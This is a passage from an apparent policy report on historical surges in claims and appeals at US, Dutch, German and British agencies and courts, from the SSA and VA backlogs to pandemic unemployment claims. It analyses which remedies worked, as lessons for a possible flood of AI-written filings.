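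The workload had risen above its earlier range by 2004 at the latest. SSA published its first plan in May 2007 and received extra money in the fiscal 2008 budget. Additional judges were at work from fiscal 2009, so capacity lagged demand by at least five years. The number of people waiting fell below its May 2007 level in fiscal 2009 and 2010, then not again until fiscal 2019, 12 years after the plan. Even then, it was above the 466,000 that SSA had promised for 2013.

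The delay fell heavily on people with good claims. The Associated Press's *Disability backlog tops 1M; thousands die on waiting list* reported in September 2017 that most of those who complete the appeals process eventually win benefits, but that some applicants would die during the wait of nearly two years. SSA did not keep the capacity it had built up. By fiscal 2023 it had 1,088 judges, who decided 29 cases a month each, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2024* (2024).

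### Veterans' disability claims

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation for injuries and illnesses that come from military service. Its regional offices make the first decision on a claim. VA counts a claim as backlogged once it has waited more than 125 days.

GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2012) traces the rise in claims to several causes. There were more new veterans, each claim listed more conditions than in the past, and some of these conditions, such as traumatic brain injuries, were hard to assess. New eligibility regulations also added work. None of these causes involved how easy it was to file a claim, so the case offers little evidence of how AI might raise demand. It is more useful as an example of an office getting more cases and harder ones at the same time, which Schmitz and colleagues expect from agentic flooding.

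VA received more claims than it decided every year from fiscal 2009 to 2012. GAO testified that the average claim took 161 days in fiscal 2009 and 260 in fiscal 2012, and that the backlog more than tripled after September 2009. At a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2013, the chairman of the veterans' committee said that VA had 895,000 pending claims, 70% of them more than 125 days old. Its accuracy rate was 86%, which meant that many decided claims would need correcting.

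The backlog peaked at 611,000 claims in March 2013. By early November it had fallen to 400,835, according to the department's own announcement, *VA Cuts Disability Claims Backlog by 34 Percent Since March* (DVIDS, 2013). A later progress report by the Senate's VA Backlog Working Group put it at nearly 188,000. VA had promised to eliminate the backlog in 2015 but did not. However, the backlog had more than tripled between 2009 and its peak, so it must have been about 200,000 or less in 2009, and the later figure was roughly a return to that level.

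### What each remedy contributed

VA attributed the fall in 2013 mainly to making its claims staff work at least 20 hours of overtime a month and to finishing the installation of the Veterans Benefits Management System, which replaced paper files with electronic ones. Nextgov's *VA Processed 100,000 Fewer Claims Than Planned Last Year* (2013) reports that VA decided 1.17 million claims in fiscal 2013, more than in any earlier year, and that it decided more claims than it received for the first time since 2008.

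In 2013 VA required at least 20 hours of overtime a month for five and a half months, which added an eighth to a normal month of about 160 hours. At that year's pace of almost 100,000 claims a month, the overtime would account for roughly 11,000 claims a month, or 60,000 in total. The backlog fell by 210,000 between March and early November, so overtime explains less than a third of the fall unless many people worked far beyond the minimum.

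VA required overtime for seven and a half months in 2012, two months longer than in 2013, but decided fewer claims. This is further evidence that something other than overtime raised output in 2013.

The electronic files are an obvious possible reason for the gain, because staff no longer had to post folders between offices or look for missing papers, and two people could work on a claim at once. It's hard to credit the system with much of the gain in 2013, though, because offices were still learning to use it and VA finished about 100,000 fewer claims than planned that year. In December 2013, auditors were still examining how the system worked, according to McCauley (2013) of VA's inspector general's office.

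The third change was the order in which VA decided claims. From spring 2013 it gave priority to claims more than two years old and issued provisional decisions on them, using the evidence already in the file. The backlog counts only claims pending for more than 125 days, so an office can reduce it by deciding the oldest claims first, without deciding any more claims than before. People who had waited longest deserved to go first, but the backlog's fall of a third in eight months exaggerates how much faster VA had become.

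Some members of Congress complained that the attention to new claims had pushed appeals to the back, creating a second backlog that Congress could not reliably track (Federal News Network, 2015). A veteran who appeals a quick refusal leaves the 125-day count and joins a slower queue. The criticism is plausible, since the same regional offices handle the early stages of appeals. But appeals had been slowing before the push began. GAO had already found that regional offices were taking 56% longer on them than several years earlier. The push probably made an existing problem worse, but it is unclear by how much.

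From fiscal 2009, when claims began to exceed decisions, VA took about four years to raise its capacity above its workload and about six to bring the backlog back down. This was quicker than SSA, and the remedies VA used explain much of the difference. Overtime requires no training period because it uses people who already know the job, and reordering the queue takes almost no resources. VA's output was also fragile, falling by 25% during the government shutdown of October 2013, according to the department.

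### Refund fraud with stolen identities

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays a refund to anyone whose employer has withheld more tax than they owe. A thief who has a person's name and Social Security number can claim a refund in that person's name. The thief makes up a job, a salary and an amount of withheld tax, files the return electronically early in the season, and has the money sent to a bank account or a prepaid debit card. The real taxpayer usually finds out when the IRS rejects their own return as a duplicate.

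Stolen-identity refund fraud worked because the IRS paid refunds after only some of its checks and completed the rest later, which GAO's *Identity Theft* (2014) describes as a "look-back" model. Employers' reports of each worker's pay (Form W-2) arrived too late in the year for the IRS to compare them with returns before paying. Quick refunds appealed to both honest filers and thieves, and once a thief had a list of names, each extra return cost very little to file.

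The thefts often hit people who would be slow to notice. George (2013), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, told a Senate committee that auditors had found over 76,000 suspicious returns for 2010 in the names of older people. The refunds totaled more than $374 million, or about $4,900 a return.

The IRS knew about identity theft by at least April 2008, when its commissioner testified about it to the Senate Finance Committee (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *2012 Annual Report to Congress*, 2012). In 2011 identity theft affected 641,052 taxpayers, according to The Tax Adviser (2012). The IRS could take more than a year to resolve a victim's case, and auditors judged that it was not helping victims effectively. *Billions of Dollars in Identity-Theft-Related Tax Refund Fraud Go Undetected* (2012), a report by the inspector general's office, TIGTA, concluded that there was much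 more fraud than the IRS was detecting.

The IRS at first estimated that it had paid $5.2 billion in fraudulent refunds in the 2013 filing season and stopped another $24.2 billion. GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2015) puts the amount paid at $5.8 billion. These figures are rough because the agency cannot count fraud it does not detect.

### The remedies and the fall in victims

The IRS began with measures it could take on its own authority. Its computers held back returns that matched the features of known frauds. In a follow-up audit, TIGTA found that the agency was getting better at detection and recommended widening these filters. The IRS also issued identity protection PINs, six-digit numbers that it requires on the holders' future returns, so a thief with only a name and a Social Security number can no longer file. The PIN protects its holders well, but at first it went mainly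 to people who had already been victims.

The IRS estimated that fraudulent payments fell to $3.1 billion in the 2014 season. In 2015 it set up the Security Summit with state tax agencies and private tax companies. According to the IRS, software companies strengthened their password rules and asked users for a second proof of identity, and debit card companies tightened their practices. The IRS also said the partners created a centre to share information about new schemes. For 2018 the IRS had employers and payroll companies print a 16-character verification code on about 66 million W-2s, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

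At the end of 2015, Congress passed a large spending law that required employers to submit W-2s by 31 January, beginning in 2017. GAO's *Preventing Potentially Billions of Dollars in ID Theft Tax Refund Fraud* (2016) explains that this could give the IRS time to match wages against returns before paying refunds. GAO had pointed to the value of such matching in 2014. The new deadline took effect nearly nine years after the commissioner first appeared before the Senate.

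The number of people reporting to the IRS that they were victims of identity theft fell from 677,000 in 2015 to 199,000 in 2018, a drop of 71%, according to Treasury & Risk (2020). False returns that the IRS confirmed and stopped fell from 1.4 million to 649,000. Thieves were probably making fewer attempts rather than getting better at avoiding the IRS's filters, because victims' reports do not depend on the filters and fell even more steeply.

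The earlier W-2 deadline cannot have caused most of the fall in victims' reports. More than 60% of it had happened by 2016, when reports were down to 376,000 and the new deadline did not yet apply. The Summit's measures fit the timing better, although the sharp drop also followed years of improvement in the filters. Measuring from 2015 also makes the result look a little better than it was, since the Summit began in response to a bad year. Thieves kept using stolen identities, and many turned to unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

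### What the checks cost honest filers

A filter that holds suspicious tax returns will also hold some genuine ones, so the IRS's Taxpayer Protection Program made filers prove who they were by answering questions that only the real taxpayer should be able to answer. The IRS selected 1.6 million returns for the program in the 2015 season. It estimated that thieves got about 7,200 returns through these checks and collected $30 million, according to GAO. The thieves could pass because someone who has stolen enough of a person's records also knows the answers.

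If only one in ten of the 1.6 million returns was genuine, 160,000 honest filers had to go through this before they got their money. For a family that relies on its refund to pay off winter bills, a delay of some weeks is a hardship, and the figures for fraud prevented do not include it. The 2015 law added another delay by barring the IRS from paying refunds that include the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, before 15 February, so that the agency would have time to check them. Millions of low-income families who had done nothing wrong now wait longer each year than better-off people who file on the same day.

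The IRS had acknowledged the problem of stolen-identity refunds by April 2008. Its filters were making a difference by 2013 or 2014, and the number of victims had fallen well below its earlier level by 2016 to 2018. These remedies mostly rationed access through identity checks, which kept out false returns and freed the staff who would have handled them to do other work.

Stolen-identity refund fraud is the closest of the three cases to AI-written filing, because electronic filing made it easy for a few people to produce a huge number of documents. Identity checks would work less well against AI-written filings, though. The IRS can reject a thief's return once it establishes who sent it, but someone who uses a chatbot to write an appeal in their own name passes every identity check, and the agency still has to read the appeal.

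## Claims companies and template lawsuits, 2012 to 2024

A claims company looks for people with similar small claims, fills in a template for each one, and takes a share of the proceeds or the costs that the losing side pays. Schmitz and colleagues expect AI to strengthen this well-established business model. A claim for a few hundred euros is rarely worth a lawyer's time to write from scratch, but it can be profitable for a company whose software writes most of it. The company's clients would pass any identity check, as would someone who appeals in their own name with a chatbot's help.

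The Netherlands responded by cutting what such companies could earn, and Germany gave its highest civil court a quicker way to settle legal questions shared by thousands of suits. Britain charged claimants fees for reasons unrelated to claims companies. Because those fees began and ended on known dates, they offer an unusually good test of whether fees deter mainly weak claims or claims of all kinds.

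### Dutch objections to property valuations

Dutch municipalities value every home and business property each year, about 9.5 million in all. Several taxes depend on these valuations, which are known as WOZ values after the law that requires them. An owner who thinks the figure is too high can object to the municipality and then go to court. If the owner wins with professional help, the municipality pays a fixed sum towards the cost of that help. A no-win-no-fee firm takes this sum as its payment, so the owner risks nothing and keeps all the tax saved.

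The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), the government's explanatory memorandum to the law that later cut these awards, describes how the firms made money. A successful objection brought in up to €592, half for the written objection and half for attending a hearing. A successful court appeal brought in €1,674. The fixed sums reflected the work that an objection took in 1995. Researchers at the University of Groningen found that firms now spent at most two hours on each objection, including overheads, and that hearings often took under five minutes per property. Firms could add arguments largely automatically, or paste in standard text with a local detail such as the name of a noisy road.

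Municipalities upheld about a third of the objections to home valuations in 2023. A firm with that success rate would earn about €200 per objection on average, or €100 an hour, so it could profit from filing objections with little regard for their merit.

When an office or court took too long, it also owed compensation for the stress of waiting, which the client passed on to the firm. The same rules applied to disputes over the tax on newly registered cars. In 2017 the tax authority paid €8.5 million to end at least 3,295 car-tax objections, and €7 million of that was compensation for delay, more than €2,100 per objection. Firms could therefore earn more from each objection by filing enough of them to slow the office down.

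### Ten years from warning to law

The *Nota van toelichting* to a draft decree, apparently from 2013, reports that firms' share of objections to home valuations rose from 6.7% in 2011 to 11.6% in 2012. According to the note, a firm could earn €9,400 by attending a two-hour hearing on forty objections. The decree would have halved the award for a home from €470 to €235, saving €2.8 million a year. The halving was not in force in 2023, when the full award for a home was €592.

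Objections to home valuations rose from 160,000 in 2015 to 204,000 in 2019, and the firms' share rose from 17% to 43%, according to figures that members of parliament put to the government, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Firms' objections therefore grew from about 27,000 to 88,000, while those that owners filed themselves fell from about 133,000 to 116,000. The firms' template objections succeeded 52% of the time, about as often as the owners' (49%).

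The Waarderingskamer, which supervises the valuations, raised the matter in a 2018 letter. Members of parliament then asked whether the municipalities' information campaigns had failed, and the justice ministry's research centre published a study of the firms in December 2020. *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021) cites all three. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government estimated payments to the firms at €12 million in 2019 and €17 million in 2020.

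The courts were falling behind too. From 2018 to 2022 they received 56,000 valuation cases and decided 50,000, or 89%. Waiting times rose for all tax cases, including those that had nothing to do with the firms. No-win-no-fee cases cost the courts about €8 million a year, a quarter of what they spent on tax litigation. The tax authority had 70 full-time staff working on car-tax disputes and nearly 16,000 cases waiting. Its other duties and a tight labour market left little room to add staff.

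Objections to home valuations more than doubled in 2023. These figures come from the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) and *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). The last column includes awards for business properties.

| Year | Average rise in home values | Homes under objection | Of which through firms | Cost awards paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.5% | 268,000 | 121,000 | €20.0m |
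| 2023 | 17.0% | 685,000 | 305,000 | €41.0m |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 355,000 | 188,000 | €32.0m |
| 2025 | 5.4% | 286,000 | 154,000 | €14.5m |
| 2026 (early count) | 10.6% | 220,000 | 36,000 | not yet known |

Firms were not the main cause of the 2023 peak in objections. Home values had jumped, and the Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024) confirms that objections filed by owners themselves also more than doubled. But the peak made the firms expensive enough for parliament to act.

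### What the cut in awards achieved

Parliament passed the *Wet herwaardering proceskostenvergoedingen WOZ en bpm* (Staatsblad, 2023) on 20 December 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. It cut legal-cost awards to a quarter of the standard sum or less and fixed the compensation for delay at a low amount. It also required authorities to pay only into an account in the owner's name, so firms had to collect from their clients.

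Even so, firms filed more objections in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022, partly because they were contesting the cuts in court. The Supreme Court had already rejected a government decree's lower rate for these disputes because the government had not justified treating them differently. In July 2024 it set aside a lower rate for objections, according to *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025). In January 2025 it upheld the new law, except where the help an owner received was clearly not no-win-no-fee, according to TaxLive. By early 2026 the firms had almost stopped advertising, and their objections had fallen by three-quarters in a year. They may have been waiting for the Supreme Court to rule before giving up the business.

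Municipalities saw little benefit at first. The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2024* (2024) found that their workload had not eased, partly because firms insisted on formal procedures and hearings. Many of the 2023 objections also went to court. Owners and firms filed 23,600 appeals over the 2023 home valuations, up from 6,700 over the 2022 valuations.

The early count for 2026 is the best evidence that the law worked. Home values rose by about as much as in 2022, but firms filed 36,000 objections, down from 121,000. Owners filed about 184,000 themselves, up from 147,000 in 2022 and 132,000 in 2025. The cut removed most of the bulk filing without making it harder for an owner to object. Some owners who objected themselves in 2026 would probably have used a firm in earlier years, so the law saved less work than the fall in firms' objections suggests.

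The regulator believes that owners' rights remain safe. It notes that most municipalities are easy to reach and that many correct mistakes without a formal objection. It also found no social media complaints about access, but this is weak evidence because people who don't know they can object won't complain about being unable to. The rise in objections filed by owners themselves is more convincing.

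Claims companies were filing more objections by 2012 and the government described the problem in about 2013, but the law that lowered cost awards came only in December 2023. Ending the surge did not require training new valuers. The number of objections was close to its 2019 level again by 2026, 14 years after the growth became visible. Counted from the regulator's 2018 letter, the law took five years and recovery about eight. Municipalities spent €107.5 million on cost awards from 2022 to 2025 alone.

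### Diesel cars and delayed flights in Germany

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had cheated emissions tests. Law firms advertised for owners and within a few years had used standard pleadings to file tens of thousands of suits, many in regions where carmakers are based. The higher regional court in Stuttgart at one point had more than 10,000 diesel appeals pending.

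Claims over delayed flights rose for a different reason. European Union law gives passengers a fixed €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance, for a long delay that is the airline's fault. A company can therefore work out a claim's value from the flight number and a database of arrival times. Passengers can sue in the local court at either end of the route, so claims are concentrated in the few courts that serve large airports. Frankfurt's local court received 10,000 to 15,000 a year, and both it and the Stuttgart court have since tried AI tools on such cases. Across Germany, flight cases passed 100,000 a year in 2023.

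The courts could not resolve the legal questions in the diesel cases quickly because defendants could keep them away from the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court. A carmaker or dealer that expected to lose could settle with the claimant before the hearing and go on contesting the same point in hundreds of lower courts. In February 2019 the court was due to hear a buyer's suit against a Volkswagen dealer, but the parties settled. The judges took the unusual step of publishing their provisional view that the software was a defect. Their first judgment on Volkswagen's own liability came in May 2020, nearly five years after the scandal broke.

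The German parliament's quickest remedy was a new kind of group action, in which a consumer association sues once on behalf of everyone who registers. It became available in November 2018, just before many claims would have expired. About 240,000 diesel car owners accepted a settlement in 2020, and many of them might otherwise have sued separately. In August 2021, the Federal Court of Justice also created a temporary panel for diesel appeals.

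In 2022, the German Judges' Association complained of very long pleadings built from blocks of standard text and asked that lower courts be able to refer a common question directly to the Federal Court of Justice. Parliament voted for a narrower measure on 26 September 2024, according to SZA's *Das neue Leitentscheidungsverfahren beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024), and the law took effect at the end of October.

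### How the lead-case procedure works

The Federal Court of Justice can now declare one of a group of similar appeals a lead case. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new leading decision procedure in Germany's Federal Court of Justice*, the court should choose the appeal that raises the widest range of open questions, and the law does not specify how many similar suits there must be. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Leitentscheidungsverfahrens beim Bundesgerichtshof* (2024) lets lower courts suspend suits that depend on the same questions. If the parties settle or withdraw the appeal, the Federal Court can still answer the questions. Its answer does not formally bind lower courts, but few are likely to ignore it.

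Almost as soon as it gained the power, on 31 October 2024, the court declared a lead case in the suits over Facebook, where outsiders had harvested users' personal data in bulk, according to *Das Leitentscheidungsverfahren* (2025). The parties did not settle, so the court answered the questions in an ordinary judgment that November and never had to rule despite a settlement. The law may still have worked, because a defendant has less reason to settle to avoid a ruling if the court will rule anyway, but one case cannot show whether the company would have settled without it.

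Lawyers who defend companies in mass suits were sceptical. Vogt (2024), in *BGH-Leitentscheidungsverfahren*, asks whether the law was well meant but badly executed. A suit must pass through the lower courts before the Federal Court of Justice can choose it, which usually takes years. The procedure also offers little help with flight claims, where the law is mostly settled but a judge still has to decide in each case whether a storm or a fault delayed the plane.

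The number of diesel suits had risen above its normal range by 2018, and the judges' association made its proposal in 2022. The lead-case law arrived about six years after the surge began, when most of the diesel suits were over. Courts could use it much sooner in a future wave of template suits, provided that the suits depend on a shared question of law.

### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

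Employment tribunals in Great Britain decide disputes between workers and employers. Claims were free until 29 July 2013, when the government introduced fees to recover some of the cost, encourage settlements and discourage weak claims. A claim for unpaid wages or another simple matter cost £160 to file and £230 for a hearing, £390 in total. An unfair dismissal or discrimination claim cost £250 to file and £950 for a hearing, £1,200 in total. People with low incomes and few savings could apply for a reduction.

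Claims by individuals, as opposed to group claims, fell from about 54,000 in the year before the fees to about 17,000 in 2016–17. The Supreme Court later put the lasting fall in claims at 66% to 70%. Other changes contributed. In 2012 the government had doubled the period of employment needed for most unfair dismissal claims, and from 2014 workers had to contact the conciliation service Acas before claiming. But the steepest drop came within months of the fees, before the Acas requirement began.

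Schlanger tested the American prison law by checking whether the remaining suits succeeded more often, and the same test works for the fees. The Supreme Court found that a consistently smaller share of claims had succeeded since the fees began, and that Acas had settled a slightly smaller share of cases. The number of claims had fallen by about two-thirds without any rise in the success rate, so the number of successful claims must have fallen by at least as much.

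The success rate is an imperfect measure because some strong claims never reach a decision. Employers could wait to see whether a worker would pay the £950 hearing fee before making an offer, and from 2014 Acas settled some good claims before anyone filed them. These practices would affect the mix of claims that tribunals decided, but they do not make it likely that the missing two-thirds of claims were mostly hopeless.

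A simple calculation suggests why fees screen claims badly. Suppose a worker is owed £300 in wages and has a 90% chance of winning. A 2013 government survey found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award, so suppose also that a winner has a 50% chance of being paid. The worker then has a 45% chance of collecting £300 and getting the £390 fee back, and a 55% chance of losing the fee, which makes an average loss of about £80. A discrimination claim worth £20,000, with only a 15% chance of winning, a £1,200 fee and the same 50% chance of payment, gains £390 on average. The fee therefore deters the claim more likely to win, because that claim is worth less money. The Supreme Court noted that low-value claims had fallen more than others.

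The Ministry of Justice estimated in its January 2017 review that 3,000 to 8,000 people had not settled through Acas and had then dropped their claims, saying they could not afford the fees. It still concluded that the fees had not prevented anyone from claiming. The fees covered about a sixth of the tribunals' costs, instead of the third the government had planned.

### The Supreme Court ruling and the rebound

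On 26 July 2017, in a case brought by the public sector union UNISON, the Supreme Court ruled that the fees had been unlawful from the start. Access to the courts is a constitutional right, and ministers had imposed the fees by order, without clear authority from Parliament to limit that right. The judges held that fees must be affordable in practice, and calculated that hypothetical low-paid families would have had to give up ordinary spending for months to pay them. The fees also made small claims pointless, even for people who could afford to pay. The court added that society benefits when workers can enforce employment law, because other employers then have a reason to obey it. It also found the higher fees indirectly discriminatory, since women and other protected groups were more likely to bring the claims that carried them.

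The Dutch cut and the British fees both reduced filing, but only the Dutch cut survived in court. This was partly because, after the Supreme Court rejected a cut by decree, the Dutch parliament passed one as a law and explained why these disputes differed from others. The law also reduced what intermediaries could earn and left the owner's own route free.

Claims by individuals rose quickly once the fees ended. In the last quarter of 2017 they were about 90% higher than a year earlier, and by 2018–19 they had reached about 35,000 a year, reversing roughly half of the fall from the level before the fees. The rest may be due to the 2012 rule change and Acas conciliation, or to workers who had stopped thinking of a tribunal as an option.

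The tribunals were badly prepared because they had let the number of judges fall while claims were low. The government had to promise refunds of about £30 million while it looked for more staff. A competition for salaried judges opened in 2018 and the recruits began work in 2019, a capacity lag of almost two years. By late 2019 individual claims took an average of about 38 weeks to finish. The backlog was still growing when the pandemic closed hearing rooms in March 2020, and claims were rising again in 2025 and 2026.

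## Benefits offices in the pandemic: unemployment insurance and Universal Credit

Starting in March 2020, the pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks. In the United States they claimed unemployment insurance, a weekly payment to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. In Britain most claimed Universal Credit, a monthly payment to working-age households on low incomes. Neither country had recorded such a large, sudden surge in claims before. Britain's benefits ministry kept paying about nine in ten new claimants on time, but American states were still far short of their own standard for paying on time in the autumn of 2023.

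### The American surge

The federal Department of Labor sets the broad rules for unemployment insurance, and 53 state and territorial agencies decide the claims. New claims nationwide rose from a little over 200,000 a week to more than 6 million a week around the start of April 2020. Washington state, which rarely had 10,000 in a week, received 180,000 in one week of March, according to MeriTalk SLG. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) reports that Michigan received about 2.5 million claims from March to May, 34 times as many as in the same months of 2019. Wyoming was the least affected of the six states that GAO visited, but its claims were still 12 times the 2019 number.

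There were more claims than people claiming. On 27 March Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three temporary programmes: a $600 weekly supplement, extra weeks for people who had used up their entitlement, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed and others whom the ordinary scheme does not cover. If it was unclear whether someone qualified for ordinary insurance, the state had to make them apply for that before Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, so one person could file two claims.

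The federal standard asks states to make 87% of first payments within 14 days, or within 21 in states that have an initial waiting week. The national record against it, from NBC Chicago for 2020 and 2021 and *Building Resilience* (2025), a federal reform plan, for the later years, was:

| Period | First payments on time |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | 93% |
| Summer 2020 | about 50% |
| June 2021 | 62% |
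| Fiscal year 2022 | 61% |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 69% |

The first three rows use a 21-day limit for every state and the last two use the 14-day limit where it applies, so the fall between 2021 and 2022 may not be real. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found in 2022 that at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for benefits in the first year after the CARES Act.

Timeliness was worst after claims had peaked. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024) examined six states, four of which were not in GAO's sample. New claims in the six states fell by almost two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2020, yet the share of first payments made on time dropped from 72% to 51%. Like Social Security's average wait for a hearing, this measure lags, because it counts a claim only when the state first pays it.

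### Money and staff

Congress acted quickly this time, passing the CARES Act within about two weeks of the first jump in claims. The states received $3.9 billion for administration over fiscal 2020 and 2021, and the Act let them hire temporary staff and rehire former employees without the usual competitive process. Average staffing in the six states the inspector general reviewed rose from 873 to 2,060 between April and June 2020. The capacity lag was therefore under four months, far shorter than for the disability judges or the veterans' claims staff.

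It was also far from enough, as five of the six states told the auditors. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 staff under the federal staffing formula, which they considered impractical. Florida nearly doubled its staff, but its claims rose to 27 times their earlier level, and some callers waited eight hours or more.

States entered the pandemic with limited capacity, partly because of how the federal government funds them. Federal money for running unemployment insurance depends largely on the number of claims, so it fell from about $3.2 billion in fiscal 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019 as unemployment declined, and states cut staff. Funding states this way is a reasonable means of avoiding paying for idle offices, but it leaves them with the least capacity at the end of a long boom.

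New staff could do only part of the work. A state has to check that a claimant earned enough to qualify and then find out why the job ended, usually by hearing from both the claimant and the employer. Arizona cut training for adjudicators, who decide these questions, from between six and eight weeks to five. Minnesota put newcomers on the phones so that experienced staff could decide claims. Michigan borrowed people from other agencies to help claimants who were locked out of their online accounts, and Florida borrowed staff from its Department of Revenue and hired contractors for its call centres.

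By the third quarter of 2021, the six states were receiving a tenth as many claims as at the peak but still made only 74% of first payments on time. The Century Foundation's *States Still Challenged in Making Timely Unemployment Payments to Laid-Off Workers* attributes the delays mostly to the damage the pandemic did to state systems, along with funding, politics and technology. The extra administrative grants ended in June 2022 everywhere except California, and ordinary grants shrink when new claims fall, but states still needed staff to handle disputed payments and fraud cases from 2020.

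### How much old software explains

Many accounts of the delays start with the states' old computer systems, some of which dated from the 1970s. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that the Labor Department's inspector general found a "clear correlation" between modernised software and the speed of first payments. According to GAO, states took an average of 50 days to begin paying the extra weeks of benefit and 38 days to begin paying the assistance for the self-employed. States with modernised systems began 15 and 8 days sooner, on average. A week or two matters a great deal to someone who owes rent, but it cannot explain delays that lasted years.

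Five of GAO's six states had already replaced their old systems, including Massachusetts and Florida, where phone queues lasted eight hours. Massachusetts's cloud-based system handled the surge in ordinary claims without crashing, but the state consistently missed the 87% standard. It also had to build a separate system for the self-employed, whose earnings no employer had reported. *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, by Georgia's state auditors, lists limited automation among the causes of delays, because staff had to be heavily involved in deciding who was eligible. New software doesn't solve that problem if staff still have to handle most claims.

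### What became of the modernisation money

In March 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to prevent fraud, widen access and speed up payment, but it later halved the sum. The department had awarded more than $780 million of the money, according to the Senate HELP Committee (2025).

Software got a small share of the funding. Snow and Elie's *Unemployment Insurance IT Modernization Grant Projects* describes $204 million in grants to 19 states for five-year projects, an average of about $11 million a state. A full replacement is estimated to cost $35 million to $85 million and take two to seven years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023). In June 2023, 34 of the 53 unemployment insurance agencies still used old software for benefits, taxes or both.

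The Department of Labor also sent "Tiger Teams" of technology and claims experts to advise states (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2024) and gave 45 states and the District of Columbia $219 million to make claiming easier. The department's Office of Inspector General concluded in *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements* (2025) that the department had not made sure those grants could demonstrate any improvement in access. Some of the projects may still have helped.

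In May 2025 the department cancelled the remaining unemployment modernization grants. It told Congress in a notice that the grants "no longer effectuate the Department's priorities", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025). Every state with an active grant on 22 May received the notice, according to the Department of Labor's *ARPA Grant Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Some of the five-year projects cannot have been finished. In June 2026 GAO (2026) still listed stabilising unemployment insurance for future downturns among its priority recommendations to the department.

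### Claims in stolen names

Thieves who had once used stolen identities to collect tax refunds turned to unemployment insurance, which had become an easier and more lucrative target. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance at first let claimants certify their own eligibility, and the $600 supplement made every claim worth more. Thieves could file online in bulk, as they had with tax returns, and claim from several states at once.

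Inspectors later found payments on claims with Social Security numbers that had been used in more than one state, belonged to dead people, or were linked to suspicious email accounts. These payments came to nearly $3.2 billion in six states. They made up 17% of what Arizona paid under the programme and the supplement, and 3% of what Massachusetts paid. The Department of Labor cites GAO's estimate that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

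False claims also took up capacity because staff had to process or investigate them. Officials in Wyoming and Michigan told GAO that the volume of claims made the false ones harder to find. Nobody knows what share of the surge was false, but Arizona's new claims dropped once it began verifying identities as people applied.

States combined several identity checks, including commercial verification services, selfies, second passwords and a shared database of suspicious claims. Florida estimated that these had prevented $23 billion of possibly fraudulent payments by August 2021, and Arizona estimated $40 billion. Both figures are much too high to treat as money saved. Florida assumed that every account it suspended would have drawn the maximum benefit for every remaining week, so its total includes any genuine claimants whose accounts were suspended. Arizona's estimate is five times the roughly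 $8 billion it paid under the programme and the supplement up to September 2021.

The evidence from Massachusetts is more modest and more believable. Before the new checks, the state disqualified false claimants in the fourth or fifth week, after it had paid them. Afterwards, it could stop the first payment. But fraudsters adapted. When Arizona tightened its checks on the programme for the self-employed, suspected fraud rose in its ordinary unemployment scheme in January 2021.

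The checks delayed benefits for honest claimants. Officials in three states said they suspended accounts during investigations, so genuine claimants under suspicion got nothing until the investigation ended. One Massachusetts claimant told GAO they had gone without benefits from November to February while sending in proof. Recipients in five of the six states said they were locked out of their online accounts and had to call to get back in, with waits of one to three hours in most states. People who spoke little English had even more difficulty, and in one state translators were available only one day a week. GAO's discussion groups were small and not representative, so they illustrate how genuine claimants were delayed but cannot be used to estimate how many were.

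### Universal Credit in spring 2020

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit through a single online system. It processed 477,000 new claims in nine days of March 2020, including 105,000 on one day, according to Civil Service World's *Thousands of DWP staff move to handle surge in Universal Credit*. Figures in *Universal Credit* (2020), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, imply that about 1.75 million new claims came due for payment in 2019, or 4,800 a day. The daily rate over the nine days in March was therefore about eleven times the 2019 average.

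DWP had spent the previous three years making first payments faster. The share of new claimants it paid on time and in full rose from 55% in January 2017 to 90% in February 2020. It automated slow steps, for instance by letting social landlords confirm a tenant's rent on a website, and texted people reminders of appointments. Each case manager's caseload rose from 154 to 573 in two years. Staff were showing signs of stress by then, so they did not have spare capacity, but much of the work on a straightforward claim no longer needed a person.

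When the new claims came in, DWP stopped reviewing existing claims for three months and moved the staff to other work. In April it set up a Virtual Service Centre, where about 3,000 redeployed staff processed new claims. By June it had trained and redeployed about 10,000 people to support Universal Credit, according to a ministerial answer in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020). It also checked evidence less strictly than usual, dropped face-to-face appointments and removed a control on self-employed claimants.

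New money and recruits arrived after the worst of the surge in claims in spring 2020, which DWP handled mostly with staff temporarily moved from other work. The Treasury added £0.2 billion in May, partly for extra staff, and in July made up to £895 million more available for staffing. Over the year, DWP hired 13,500 work coaches, whose main job is to help claimants find work.

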